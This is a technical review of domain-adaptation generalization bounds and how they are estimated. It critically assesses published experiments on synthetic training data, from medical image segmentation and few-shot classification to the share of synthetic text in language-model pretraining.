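Ben-David and colleagues estimate a discrepancy from unlabelled inputs by giving every source input the label 0 and every target input the label 1. They then train a discriminator to predict these labels. Let $e_S$ be the share of source inputs that it assigns to the target, and $e_T$ the share of target inputs that it assigns to the source. If $H$ contains the opposite of each of its models, then on the two samples

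$$\sup_{h\in H}\big|\Pr_{\hat S}[h(x)=1]-\Pr_{\hat T}[h(x)=1]\big|=1-\min_{H}\,(e_S+e_T).$$

If the best discriminator in $H$ is wrong on 30% of each sample, the estimate is 0.4. If it does no better than guessing, the estimate is 0.

This formula covers regions where a single model predicts 1, but the classical bound needs regions where two models disagree. In *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022), Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues train two models together to agree on source inputs and disagree on target inputs. They then repeat this with source and target swapped and keep the larger value. If one model is fixed, as in the disparity discrepancy, only the other needs training. With more than two classes, the second model can disagree by predicting any of several labels. Sicilia and colleagues use the fixed model's second-ranked label, a heuristic that may miss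 the largest disagreement.

The estimate can be too low or too high. It tends to be too low because training seldom finds the best discriminator, which is computationally hard even for linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they have a lower limit where the theorem needs an upper one. The estimate can be too high because a flexible network may memorize both samples and separate them perfectly even if $S$ and $T$ are the same distribution. Testing the discriminator on fresh inputs exposes memorization and gives a reliable lower limit on the discrepancy, which can prove that two distributions differ but not that they are close.

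### How much unlabelled data the estimate needs

The published form of Theorem 2 adds a term for estimating the divergence from $m$ unlabelled inputs per domain. For a class of VC dimension $d$ it is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

With $d=10$, $m=10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, this is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{198.1+3.7}{10{,}000}}\approx0.57.$$

Even if the source risk, the measured divergence and the joint error were all zero, the theorem's bound on target error would be higher than the error rate of a coin flip. The printed constant is twice as large as it needs to be, because the theorem contains half the divergence but adds the estimation error of the whole divergence. Halving that error gives 0.28. Reducing the printed term to 0.05 takes about two million inputs per domain.

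A different argument gives a much smaller term. Take the pair of models with the largest true gap between $S$ and $T$. Averaged over all possible samples, the largest measured gap is at least as large as the true gap of this pair, because the maximum always includes it. The measured maximum therefore overstates the discrepancy on average. Replacing a single input changes it by at most $1/m$, so by McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity strays from its mean, the true discrepancy exceeds the measured one by at most

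$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. For 10,000 inputs this is 0.017. The VC dimension has not become irrelevant, since a richer class fits more of the noise in the two samples and so raises the measured value itself. But that increase is often far smaller than the worst case that the printed term allows for. The argument does require the exact maximum over the class, which training a discriminator doesn't supply.

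### Kernel averages

The MMD needs no training. Its square is the average kernel value between two source inputs, plus the average between two target inputs, minus twice the average between a source and a target input:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}_{S,S}K(x,x')+\mathbb{E}_{T,T}K(x,x')-2\,\mathbb{E}_{S,T}K(x,x').$$

We can estimate each part by averaging over pairs of sampled inputs. When each sample has 10,000 inputs, using every pair takes a hundred million kernel values for the last part alone. Redko and colleagues point out that an unbiased estimate of the squared MMD can be computed in time proportional to the sample size. This estimate is noisier because it uses far fewer pairs.

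The sampling error of the MMD shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ whatever the dimension of the inputs. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, use the term

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2}{m}}\left(2+\sqrt{\ln\frac4\delta}\right),$$

where $\kappa^2$ is the largest kernel value. For a Gaussian kernel and 10,000 inputs per domain, this is 0.08 at 95% confidence. The bound on target risk then multiplies both the MMD and its sampling error by the norm of the loss in the kernel space, so a loss of norm 5 turns 0.08 into 0.41.

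The width of the kernel also affects the MMD. Almost all kernel values between different inputs are 0 if the kernel is very narrow and 1 if it is very wide. In both cases, the true MMD is close to zero for most pairs of distributions, however different they are. Breitholtz and Johansson calculate the MMD for several widths and keep the largest value.

### Optimal transport

For two samples of $n$ inputs each, some optimal transport plan pairs every source input with exactly one target input. The estimated Wasserstein distance is the average distance between paired inputs. Exact solvers are slow for large samples, so people often use the Sinkhorn algorithm, which adds an entropy penalty and runs quickly on graphics processors.

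The difficulty is the number of samples needed to estimate the distance. In $d$ dimensions, $n$ points leave gaps of roughly $n^{-1/d}$ between neighbours, so two samples from the *same* distribution appear to be about that far apart. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gives a sampling error that shrinks like $n^{-1/\max(d,2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimension | Rate at 10,000 samples | Rate at 1,000,000 samples | Extra data needed to halve the error |
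|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.87 | about $10^{30}$ times |
| 2,048 | 0.996 | 0.993 | about $10^{616}$ times |

The last row is the number of features that ResNet-50, a common image network, computes just before its final layer. Real data often lie close to a set of much lower dimension, and the dimension of that set then determines the rate.

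As with the discriminator, most of this error is overestimation. If no two inputs are more than a distance $D$ apart, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true Wasserstein distance exceeds the measured one by at most $D\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, whatever the dimension. High dimension therefore loosens the transport bound but does not invalidate it. With 10,000 samples in ten dimensions and a loss with Lipschitz constant 5, the bound can add about 2 to the risk even when there is no shift.

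### What the estimates leave out

Unlabelled inputs, however many, don't reveal whether covariate shift holds or, as in the impossibility constructions, how large the joint error $\lambda$ is.

Even with target labels, it is hard to show that $\lambda$ is small. Researchers can put an upper limit on $\lambda$ by training one model on both domains and testing it on held-out examples. With 500 labelled test examples from each domain, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.06 to each error rate at 95% confidence overall, so the limit is at least 0.12 even if the model makes no mistakes. Sicilia and colleagues found that such limits varied widely and were often large.

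They avoid the problem by changing the theorem. Let $\hat\lambda$ be the smallest sum of errors that one model in $H$ reaches on the two *samples*. Theirs is a PAC-Bayes bound on the average risk under a distribution $\nu$ over $H$, which the learner may choose after seeing the data. A second distribution $\nu_0$, the prior, has to be fixed beforehand. With $m$ target inputs,

$$R_T(\nu)\le\hat R_S(\nu)+\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\nu}\,\widehat{\mathrm{disc}}_h+\hat\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\nu_0)+\ln(2\sqrt m)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

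Here $\widehat{\mathrm{disc}}_h$ is the discrepancy between the two samples with one model fixed at $h$. The triangle inequalities are applied directly to the samples, so the bound needs no term for the error in estimating the discrepancy. The only sampling error is between the target sample and $T$.

The training errors of any single model give an upper limit on $\hat\lambda$, and in most of the experiments this limit was close to zero. This is weaker evidence for adaptation than it looks, because a network that can memorize both samples has $\hat\lambda=0$ even if the two labelling rules are unrelated. In the version of the even-and-odd example where source labels are all 0 and target labels all 1, a model that predicts from parity fits both samples perfectly. The bound remains valid only because such a rich class also makes the divergence large.

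The expectation over $\nu$ takes a lot of computation, since each model drawn needs its own search for the worst disagreement. A hundred draws require training a hundred more networks, and the average is still uncertain by up to 0.14 at 95% confidence. Sicilia and colleagues instead calculate the divergence once, for the network at the centre of $\nu$. To this they add the differences between that network's error and the average error under $\nu$ on the two samples. The added amount averaged 0.007 across more than 4,000 experiments, but measuring the difference on the target sample again requires labels.

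### Bounds with numbers filled in

Very few papers calculate their own bounds. Breitholtz and Johansson list 25 publications with adaptation bounds and find that none reports the value of its complete bound. They then choose four types of bound that are computable for a neural network, put them in PAC-Bayes form and calculate them under favourable conditions.

The researchers built two tasks in which covariate shift and coverage hold by construction. One uses handwritten digits from MNIST and MNIST-M, a version with patches of photographs behind the digits. The share of MNIST-M images in the source rises from one twelfth for the digit 0 to ten twelfths for the digit 9, and the target consists of the remaining images. The model has to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The other task uses chest X-rays from two collections, with about 246,000 source and 90,000 target images, and the model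 has to predict whether an image shows no finding. In both tasks the density ratio is at most about 11, and the researchers used the exact ratio to compute the bounds. They trained three kinds of network, with five random seeds for most experiments.

With a prior that ignores the data, all four bounds were above 1. The one based on importance weighting shows why. With its free parameter set to one half and a density ratio of at most $B$, it reads

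$$R_T(\nu)\le2\hat R_w(\nu)+\frac{2B\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\nu_0)+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}{m},$$

where $m$ is now the number of source examples. Training moves a network's weights far from any prior chosen in advance. If the KL divergence is 5,000, then with $B=11$ and 50,000 examples the last term is 2.2. The density ratio multiplies a sampling term that was already large.

Breitholtz and Johansson therefore trained the network briefly on part of the source data and centred the prior on the resulting weights. They then continued training on all the data and evaluated the bound on the part that the prior hadn't used. If this reduces the KL divergence to 100, the last term in the example falls to 0.045. With this prior, some of the bounds dropped below 1. The tightest was an additive bound that needs target labels for one of its terms. The importance-weighted bound was nearly as tight and doesn't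 need target labels.

This success depends on knowing the weights. When the KL divergence is close to zero, the importance-weighted bound is little more than a weighted test on held-out source data, and that test is accurate if the weights are correct. Estimating the weights would add the bias discussed earlier.

The MMD bound did worse because the MMD between the images was large and training the classifier couldn't reduce it. Its stated conditions are also too weak. Breitholtz and Johansson require only that some function in the kernel space lie above the model's expected loss, whereas the proof needs the loss itself to be in the space, with norm at most 1. Adding 1 to a Gaussian kernel puts the constant function 1 in the space with norm 1. That function lies above every 0-1 loss, and the addition leaves the MMD unchanged. The condition then holds for the model that is right on even multiples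 and wrong on odd ones, whose target risk is 1 at an MMD of 0.0014. (The bound also assumes coverage, but moving 1% of the source probability to odd multiples supplies that and hardly changes the example.)

None of the bounds was good for deciding when to stop training. They were not lowest when target error was lowest, because the KL divergence grows during training even while target error is still falling. The bounds did tend to be lower for architectures with lower target error, but Breitholtz and Johansson tested only three architectures and call for a more thorough study.

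Non-vacuous bounds have become easier to obtain when the training and target distributions are the same. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) report a computable bound below the trivial value for every network they evaluated, including image classifiers with 600 million parameters. The bound applies to the trained network itself rather than to a randomly perturbed version of it. But it assumes no shift, so it would replace only the part of an adaptation bound that covers sampling error.

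### Ranking sources by their distance

A discrepancy that is useless as a bound could still show which of two sources is better. Ben-David and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews of apparel, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, with 1,600 labelled and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type. They predicted whether a review was positive or negative from counts of common words and word pairs, always with apparel as the target. They used a linear discriminator to measure the distance between each source's reviews and the apparel reviews.

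They write that this distance "correlates well" with the loss from training in one domain and testing in another, but they give no coefficient. More distant sources led to higher target error, but with only four sources, this ordering would occur by chance once in 24 times. They also varied the weight on source and target data. The weight that minimized an approximation of their bound gave a low test error in each case they plotted.

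The same calculation does not give a useful bound on target error. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of guessing. Ben-David and colleagues also left out the estimation term on the grounds that the unlabelled sample was large, but with a VC dimension of 1,601 and 5,000 reviews per domain, the term as printed in their paper is 9.7.

Sicilia and colleagues ran a much larger test, with more than 12,000 models on five collections of data: digit images, two sets of pictures in different styles (PACS and Office-Home), Amazon reviews, and texts labelled for how their sentences relate to each other. They measured the Spearman correlation between the estimated divergence and the absolute difference between a model's source and target error. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

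| Data | Divergence over all pairs of models | Divergence with the trained model fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Sentence relations | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| PACS and Office-Home | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Amazon reviews | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| All together | 0.54 | 0.58 |

On the Amazon reviews, the divergence over all pairs of models didn't rank the gaps at all. These experiments used different models and domain pairs from the earlier ones, so they don't refute the sentiment result, but they make four sources seem weak evidence for it. Holding one model in each pair fixed as the trained model usually helped, as the theory predicts, but it hurt on the two picture collections.

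The pooled coefficients are higher than most of the separate ones. Pooling favors a measure that distinguishes collections with larger shifts from those with smaller ones, but a practitioner usually has to choose among sources for a single task. The experiments also include pairs drawn from the same distribution, which are easy to tell from real shifts. Even so, both divergences did better than a statistic designed to detect shift, which had a pooled correlation of 0.29.

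The experiment can't show whether a low coefficient means that the true divergence is a poor guide to the gap between source and target error, or that the training procedure estimated the divergence badly. Even a high coefficient wouldn't mean that the divergence predicts target error, because a model that does badly on both distributions can have a small gap and a high target error.

### Predicting the harm from a model update

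Anjidani and colleagues study a related decision. Somebody has a model $h$ trained on $S$, fine-tunes it on data from $T$ to get $h'$, and wants to know how much the risk on $S$ will change. Under covariate shift, their bound on the size of the change is the sum of

- the gaps between training and true risk of each model on its own distribution;
- the average distance between the outputs of $h$ and $h'$ on the target sample, times the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the output;
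- the Wasserstein distance between $S$ and $T$, times the sum of the two models' Lipschitz constants in the input;
- sampling terms.

The inequality uses the transport argument correctly, but the calculated version isn't a guaranteed bound because it replaces each Lipschitz constant with respect to the input by the 99th percentile of the loss gradient's norm on held-out data. This percentile can entirely miss an abrupt change in the model within a region that contains half a percent of the data. Anjidani and colleagues state their guarantee on the condition that the percentile is at least as large as the true constant, which will seldom be true. They also calculate transport with squared distances, so a uniform shift of 0.1 counts as 0.01, although its Wasserstein distance is 0.1.

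The paper reports that the bound was 5.6 to 29.8 times the true change in an experiment with DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles. These ratios don't measure the bound's tightness, because each divides a simplified ranking score, in units of network output, by a change in error in percentage points. Expressing the error as a fraction would make every ratio a hundred times larger. The experiments on artificial data allow a better comparison. In the seven runs the paper lists in detail, the calculated total is 34 to 131 times the true change in risk. This total omits the sampling terms, and with 1,000 examples the term for label noise alone would add about 1.0 to a bound on a change of 0.047.

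The algebra in the paper's appendix contradicts its claim that the bound at least grows at the right rate in a worked case, ridge regression with a shifted mean. In one dimension, take a true slope of 1, a penalty of 1, and normal inputs with variance 1 and mean 0 under $S$. If the target mean is 0.1, retraining moves the learned slope from 0.5 to 0.5025, which changes the source risk by 0.0025. If the target mean is 0.01, the source risk changes by 0.000025. The true change shrinks a hundredfold while the Wasserstein distance shrinks tenfold, so the bound becomes relatively looser as the shift gets smaller.

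The ranking results are better. Across 20 candidate models trained on photographs and then fine-tuned on sketches, a score built from the bound had a Spearman correlation of 0.944 with the change in source risk. At one threshold that counted 11 of the 20 updates as harmful, the score separated them perfectly from the harmless ones. But Anjidani and colleagues note that the measured distance between photographs and sketches was nearly the same for every candidate. The ranking therefore came from the difference between the old and new models' outputs, so the experiment gives no evidence that the discrepancy predicts harm. A baseline that uses only the model's average confidence was almost as good, with a correlation of −0.874.

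Their other DomainNet experiment did vary the distance. They added labelled paintings in five rounds of 50, choosing those close to the photographs under either the transport measure or the MMD. Both distances fell in every round. When they chose paintings by transport, the rank correlation between the distance and the change in source error over the five rounds was 0.7. When they used the MMD, it was −0.7, so rounds with smaller distances tended to have larger changes in error. Meanwhile, the models' outputs had moved much further apart, which a distance between inputs can't measure. Five rounds are too few to compare the two measures, but they do show that the change in error need not shrink as the discrepancy falls.

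### Source error as a predictor

When models are trained on the same data, the discrepancy over all of $H$ and the joint error are the same for every model, so the classical bound ranks the models by source risk alone. Experiments are needed to test whether this ranking matches the ranking by target error.

Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network architectures only on generated images, separately for each image generator. The architectures came from 14 families, ranging from simple convolutional networks to transformers, with properties such as depth, width and activation function chosen at random. The researchers then compared each network's error on held-out generated images with its error on photographs. Within each generator, the two errors had a strong linear relationship. It was strongest for Qwen-Image, where a straight line explained 92% of the variation in error on photographs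 ($r^2 = 0.92$).

The ranking by synthetic error was good, even though the additive bound would probably be useless here because another network separated the photographs from the generated images so well. The classifier that the same researchers trained to fail on photographs would lie far from the line.

A high $r^2$ across very different architectures can still leave considerable uncertainty about how any two of them compare. If the real error rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an $r^2$ of 0.92 means that deviations from the fitted line have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Two networks with the same synthetic error would then typically differ by about three points on photographs. Synthetic error can then be used to rule out poor architectures, but not to pick the best of several good ones. A high correlation also doesn't show how large the real error is, since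 real error can rise linearly with synthetic error and still be much higher. Odunlami and colleagues recommend real data for validation and for choosing between models.

Lower source risk can also go with higher target risk, as it did for the two filters in the mail example. This can happen across a whole family of models if they differ in how much they use a cue that works only on the source. Suppose a generator gives its bears slightly warmer colours than its cats, and real photographs have no such difference. Let a model rely on colour for a share $u$ of images and be wrong on 10% of the rest. Colour is always right on synthetic images, so the synthetic error is $0.1(1-u)$. On photographs, using colour amounts to guessing, so the real error is $0.1(1-u)+0.5u$. At $u=0$ both errors are 0.10. At $u=0.5$ the synthetic error is 0.05 and the real error is 0.30. Across such models $r^2$ between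 the two errors is 1, but the model with the lowest synthetic error has the highest real error.

The sign of the slope therefore matters as much as $r^2$, and finding it requires a small number of real labels. A single set of 200 labelled photographs can test all 90 networks. Each measured error has a standard error of at most 3.5 points, which is enough to find the direction of the line if real error rates range over tens of points.

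## Experiments that vary the synthetic data

To learn how changing the training data affects error, researchers have to train the same model on several mixtures of real and synthetic data and measure each version's error on real data, because a correlation across existing models can't establish the effect. The solvable models predict that this error falls and then rises as synthetic examples are added, and that it starts rising sooner when the generator is worse.

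### Brain scans from a degraded generator

Shidani and colleagues checked both predictions on a medical task, marking multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. They trained a segmentation model on 100 real scans, or about 4,500 slices, from one research organization. For each real slice, they added between 0.25 and 8 synthetic slices from a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. They tested the segmentation model on another 20 real scans.

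Loss on the test scans kept falling as the researchers added real scans, but it fell and then rose when they added synthetic slices instead. They then degraded the generator by stopping it 50, 150 or 300 steps before the end of its 600 steps, which leaves noise in the pictures. Noisier slices made the loss rise more sharply and lowered the best ratio. Runs with three random seeds gave the same pattern. The loss curve for synthetic data has the shape calculated for estimating a mean from pooled data.

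Shidani and colleagues trained the generator on the remaining scans from the same organization, part of a collection of more than 200,000, so the synthetic slices could pass on information from patients whom the segmentation model never saw. A hospital with only 100 scans would lack this advantage, and the experiment probably overstates what a generator built from scarce data would add.

A second trial took its 100 training scans from a different organization but kept the same generator and test scans. Undamaged synthetic slices now helped a great deal because they resembled the target more closely than the real training scans. Slices from the generator stopped 300 steps early helped less than extra scans from that other organization.

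The results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, are less clear. A small network was trained on 500 real images plus synthetic ones from generators of three qualities. With the best generator, accuracy rose as synthetic images were added, so there was no U-shaped curve in the range tested, although one may appear at higher ratios of synthetic to real images. With the two worse generators, the gains shrank or turned into losses. The range tested is uncertain, because the text lists ratios up to 5 but the table of settings goes up to 9. Here too, the generator was trained on far more real images than the classifier, 50,000 against 500.

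### One or two synthetic examples per real one

Shidani and colleagues recommend one to two synthetic examples for each real one, which is a synthetic share of 0.5 to 0.67 when all examples count equally. They base this partly on the brain scans, where a ratio of 2 did best, and partly on plots of their own bound for various noise levels and distances. The plots aren't independent evidence, since they only show what the formula gives for the values put into it.

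The formula also gives a ratio close to the best one observed for the brain scans, 1.958 against 2. But the researchers tried only ratios of 1, 2 and 4, so the true optimum could lie anywhere from 1 to 4. The theorem determines the ratio only up to an unknown constant factor, which the calculation sets to 1.

A bigger problem is that Shidani and colleagues used the variation of the pixel values in the calculation, while the theorem requires the variance of the noise in the labels. Rescaling the pixels changes their variation but not the task, so normalization moves the recommended ratio of synthetic to real slices from 1.958 to 0.12. With 4,500 real slices, this reduces the recommended number of synthetic slices from about 8,800 to 540.

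The researchers also did not measure the discrepancy in the theorem. The curves use the number of missing denoising steps as a proxy for it. For the formula, the researchers compared how much energy real and synthetic images have at each spatial frequency, which gave a distance of 0.85. This measure ignores where patterns lie in an image, so two sets of images can match perfectly on it and still show different things. The researchers also calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which fits a normal distribution to the features that an image network extracts from each set and compares the two distributions. FID ranked the useful and useless additions correctly, but it does not indicate how much synthetic data to add.

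The discrepancy was known exactly only in a toy regression with 15 noisy real points and a chosen function as the generator. The predicted weight on the generator was close to the best weight in that regression, though slightly too high when the generator was very poor. For the scans, the theory predicted the shape of the curve in advance, but the match between 1.958 and 2 adds little evidence for it.

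Shidani and colleagues argue that a usable formula would save up to 90% of the computing time needed to try every ratio. Their full sweep took 222 GPU hours, including 36 for the run at a ratio of 2, so training only that model would have saved 84%. Because the prediction depends on the units of the image, a short sweep is safer.

### Few-shot image classification

For each of ten standard image datasets, Nguyen and colleagues took 16 real images per class and generated 500 more with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that they first fine-tuned on the real images. They then used the real and synthetic images to fine-tune CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions. They added two terms from their bound to the training loss. A discrepancy term penalizes differences between the model's outputs on real and synthetic images in the same cluster, and a robustness term does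 the same for pairs of synthetic images.

Average accuracy was 84.2% with real images alone, 86.3% with DataDream, the best earlier method, and 87.0% with the paper's method. A version that used less compute, with 64 synthetic images per class and no fine-tuning of the generator, reached 86.4%. The 87.0% result comes from one random seed, whereas the figures for the other methods are averages over three, so the 0.7-point lead over DataDream is uncertain.

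Two of the ten collections account for about three quarters of the total gain over real images alone. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 74.3% on aircraft types and from 87.5% to 93.1% on car models. On six of the other eight collections, including ImageNet, the gain was 0.6 percentage points or less.

Removing the extra terms one at a time shows how much each contributes. The four collections in this test were satellite images, textures, aircraft and cars.

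| Terms in the loss | Satellite | Textures | Aircraft | Cars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.5 | 74.1 | 72.5 | 92.6 | 83.2 |
| Robustness only | 94.6 | 74.4 | 73.1 | 93.1 | 83.8 |
| Discrepancy only | 94.3 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 93.0 | 84.1 |
| Both | 94.7 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 93.1 | 84.2 |

The discrepancy term alone raises the average by 0.9 points, and adding the robustness term brings almost no further gain. Nguyen and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite and stress the robustness term. Differences this small on a single seed can't show which term matters more. Even with neither term, accuracy on aircraft was 13 points higher than with real images alone, so most of the benefit came from the synthetic images themselves.

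The weights in the loss matter for the theory of mixtures. Synthetic images made up 97% of the examples, but on nine of the ten collections their average loss had a quarter of the weight given to the average loss on real images. The synthetic share of the total weight was therefore 0.2, and each real image counted 125 times as much as a synthetic one. For cars, the tenth collection, the share was 0.5. The bounds with free weights also support setting the weight of the synthetic data separately from its quantity, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't derive these values from the bounds. They set them by hand, close to the values in DataDream.

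Unlike in the brain-scan trials, Nguyen and colleagues measured the discrepancy directly, as a distance between model outputs. On the texture and aircraft collections, training runs that ended with lower values of both terms generally had higher accuracy. That comparison covers only four training methods per collection, and two of them minimize the terms by design. The researchers never compared the whole bound with the actual error, so they used the theory to choose a loss function but not to make a numerical prediction.

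### A test of the three phases

Wang and colleagues predict that if the synthetic data lack rare cases, error falls quickly, levels off and then falls again. They tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, and treated each category as one fact to learn. They gave category $i$ a frequency proportional to $i^{-2}$ and left categories 71 to 100 out of the synthetic data. The synthetic images were photographs with added blur, noise, snow and similar damage, rather than images from a generator.

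Real images made up 6.25% of each training set. The formula therefore puts the breakpoints at

$$70^2=4{,}900\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{4{,}900}{0.0625}=78{,}400$$

examples, up to constants. The researchers trained an 18-layer network on between 100 and a million images. Loss on the common categories fell first, overall progress then slowed, and accuracy on the missing categories finally rose. The breakpoints were a real prediction, since they follow from numbers fixed beforehand, though the experiment involved no measured discrepancy.

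The choice of test images makes the phases much easier to see. The lemma concerns error under the same skewed distribution as the real training data, in which categories 71 to 100 together make up 0.26% of cases. Learning all of them perfectly could lower that error by at most 0.26 percentage points. Wang and colleagues tested on equal numbers of images from every category, so the missing categories made up 30% of the test.

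The assumption of independent examples is also harder to justify for the largest training sets. At the stated frequencies, a million images would include about 38,000 real images from the most common category, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training photographs per category. The same set would include between four and eight real images of each missing category. The experiment confirms that a network learns a category late if the category appears late, but it doesn't test how language models acquire rare facts. A further simulation uses several shares of synthetic data to evaluate the lemma's own assumptions, without training a model.

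### Valuing data by discrepancy

Suppose several contributors offer data sets and a buyer wants to know which would train the best model. Training a model on each takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues instead score each data set by a weighted sum of four terms from their generalization bound: the loss on the contributor's data, the MMD between those data and a test sample, the kernel term for how hard the labels are to learn, and a term that depends only on the size and composition of the data.

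Computing the score took 8 seconds per contributor on an image task, compared with 627 seconds for training a model. The MMD and kernel terms ranked five contributors in nearly the same order whether Wang and colleagues used 100 or 4,000 of the contributors' images.

The language-model experiments covered three tasks. For judging sentiment, ten contributors offered mixtures of film reviews and synthetic financial texts. For the other two tasks, four contributors offered instructions with responses, and 100 offered worked mathematics problems. The next table gives Spearman correlations between the score and the performance of models trained on each contributor's data. The second number in each cell is the highest correlation among five earlier valuation methods, most of which use the model's gradients.

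| Model | Sentiment | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.87 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.08 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.71 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.26 / 0.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81 / 0.32 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.41 / 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.84 / 0.79 | −0.80 / 0.80 | 0.27 / 0.15 |

The score performs best in nine of the twelve comparisons and ties in one, and no single rival does nearly as well overall. However, the instruction results are weak evidence because there were only four contributors, and with the Llama model the score nearly reversed the true order. The correlations on mathematics are low, and a value of 0.14 across 100 contributors is hard to distinguish from zero.

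Wang and colleagues report no version of the score without the discrepancy term, so their results don't show whether that term helps. They set the four weights by linear regression, but the regression's target was the average of the loss and the MMD, which are two of the score's own terms. Least squares can match that target exactly by giving those two terms a weight of one half each and the others zero. So if the regression used the same quantities as the score, the kernel and composition terms dropped out, and the large weight on the MMD reflects the choice of target and isn't evidence that the MMD predicts performance.

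The design of the tasks adds to the doubt. Each sentiment contributor supplied 14,000 texts, and the number of real ones fell from 9,000 for the first contributor to none for the last. The real texts were film reviews, like the test set. If the distance of each kind of text from the test set hardly varies between contributors, the MMD term depends only on the mixing proportions and ranks contributors by their share of real data, which a buyer could also do by counting the real texts. The contributors in the other two language tasks also differ mainly in that share. A fair evaluation would compare the score with this count and include contributors with equal shares of real data but synthetic data of different quality.

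The instruction task also varies the synthetic share in post-training, the stage that teaches a pretrained language model to follow requests. Each contributor had 77,000 real examples and between 9,000 and 180,000 synthetic ones, so the synthetic share ranged from 10% to 70%. Because the amount of data rose with the synthetic share, their effects can't be separated, and the correlations can't be used to tell which mixture did best.

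### Synthetic shares in pretraining

Experiments on pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, are much larger. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed unfiltered web text with three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in the style of an encyclopedia, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and newly written textbooks. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, mixed filtered web text with pages rewritten as tables, mathematics problems, tutorials and FAQs. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports runs of about a trillion tokens in which synthesized documents supplement a limited stock of real ones.

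| Study | Model size | Synthetic text | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 0.2 to 1 billion | Rewritten web pages | About 30% |
| Kang and colleagues | 0.2 to 1 billion | Textbooks | Often below 5% in small runs, higher in large ones |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion | Synthesized documents | About 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion | Synthesized documents | About 25% |
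| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | Rewritten web pages | 60% to 80% |

None of these optima is precise. The search by Kang and colleagues lists ten shares, none between 20% and 50%, so "about 30%" can only mean somewhere in that gap. The 6-billion-parameter model in *Continually self-improving AI* did best at the highest share tried, and an even higher one might have done better. In the sweep by Niklaus and colleagues, every share from 60% to 90% averaged 16.7 or 16.8 across 12 benchmarks. Repeated runs of one mixture had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so these shares are indistinguishable.

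Even so, mixing rewritten text with web text clearly helped. At the larger data budgets, models that Kang and colleagues trained on a mixture containing one-third rewritten text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. Niklaus and colleagues also found that mixtures did better than synthetic text alone for all four of their formats, by 0.1 to 2.0 points.

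The studies disagree about model size. Kang and colleagues found that a high share of synthetic data hurt larger models more, while *Continually self-improving AI* found that the best share was higher for the larger model. The results possibly differ because the second study didn't have enough real text and had to repeat it. If a larger model stops learning from repeated text sooner, it gains more from fresh synthetic text.

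"Share" can also mean different things. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) includes the real documents in the synthetic stream with their rewrites. With one rewrite per document and half of each batch drawn from that stream, only a quarter of the documents a model sees are synthetic. The rewrites are shorter than the real documents, so they make up about 18% of the tokens.

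### Why replacing real text can help

Kang et al. and Niklaus et al. both held the total number of tokens fixed, so each synthetic token replaced a real one. In the bounds for mixtures, synthetic data help by enlarging the sample, but in these experiments the sample stays the same size. If the real training text came from the target distribution, the noise term would be the same for every share of synthetic data and the bias would grow with that share, so the best share would be zero.

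The positive optimum must therefore have another source. The simplest explanation is that web text isn't the target. Kang and colleagues measured loss on books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and other collections, and Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks made up largely of questions. Web text and rewritten text then both differ from the target, and their discrepancies can partly cancel. Suppose web text falls 1 unit short of the target on some average property and rewritten text exceeds it by 2. A mixture with one third rewritten text matches the target on that property, however much web text is available. Another possibility, which the bounds don't cover, is that a network learns faster from clean, well-organized text.

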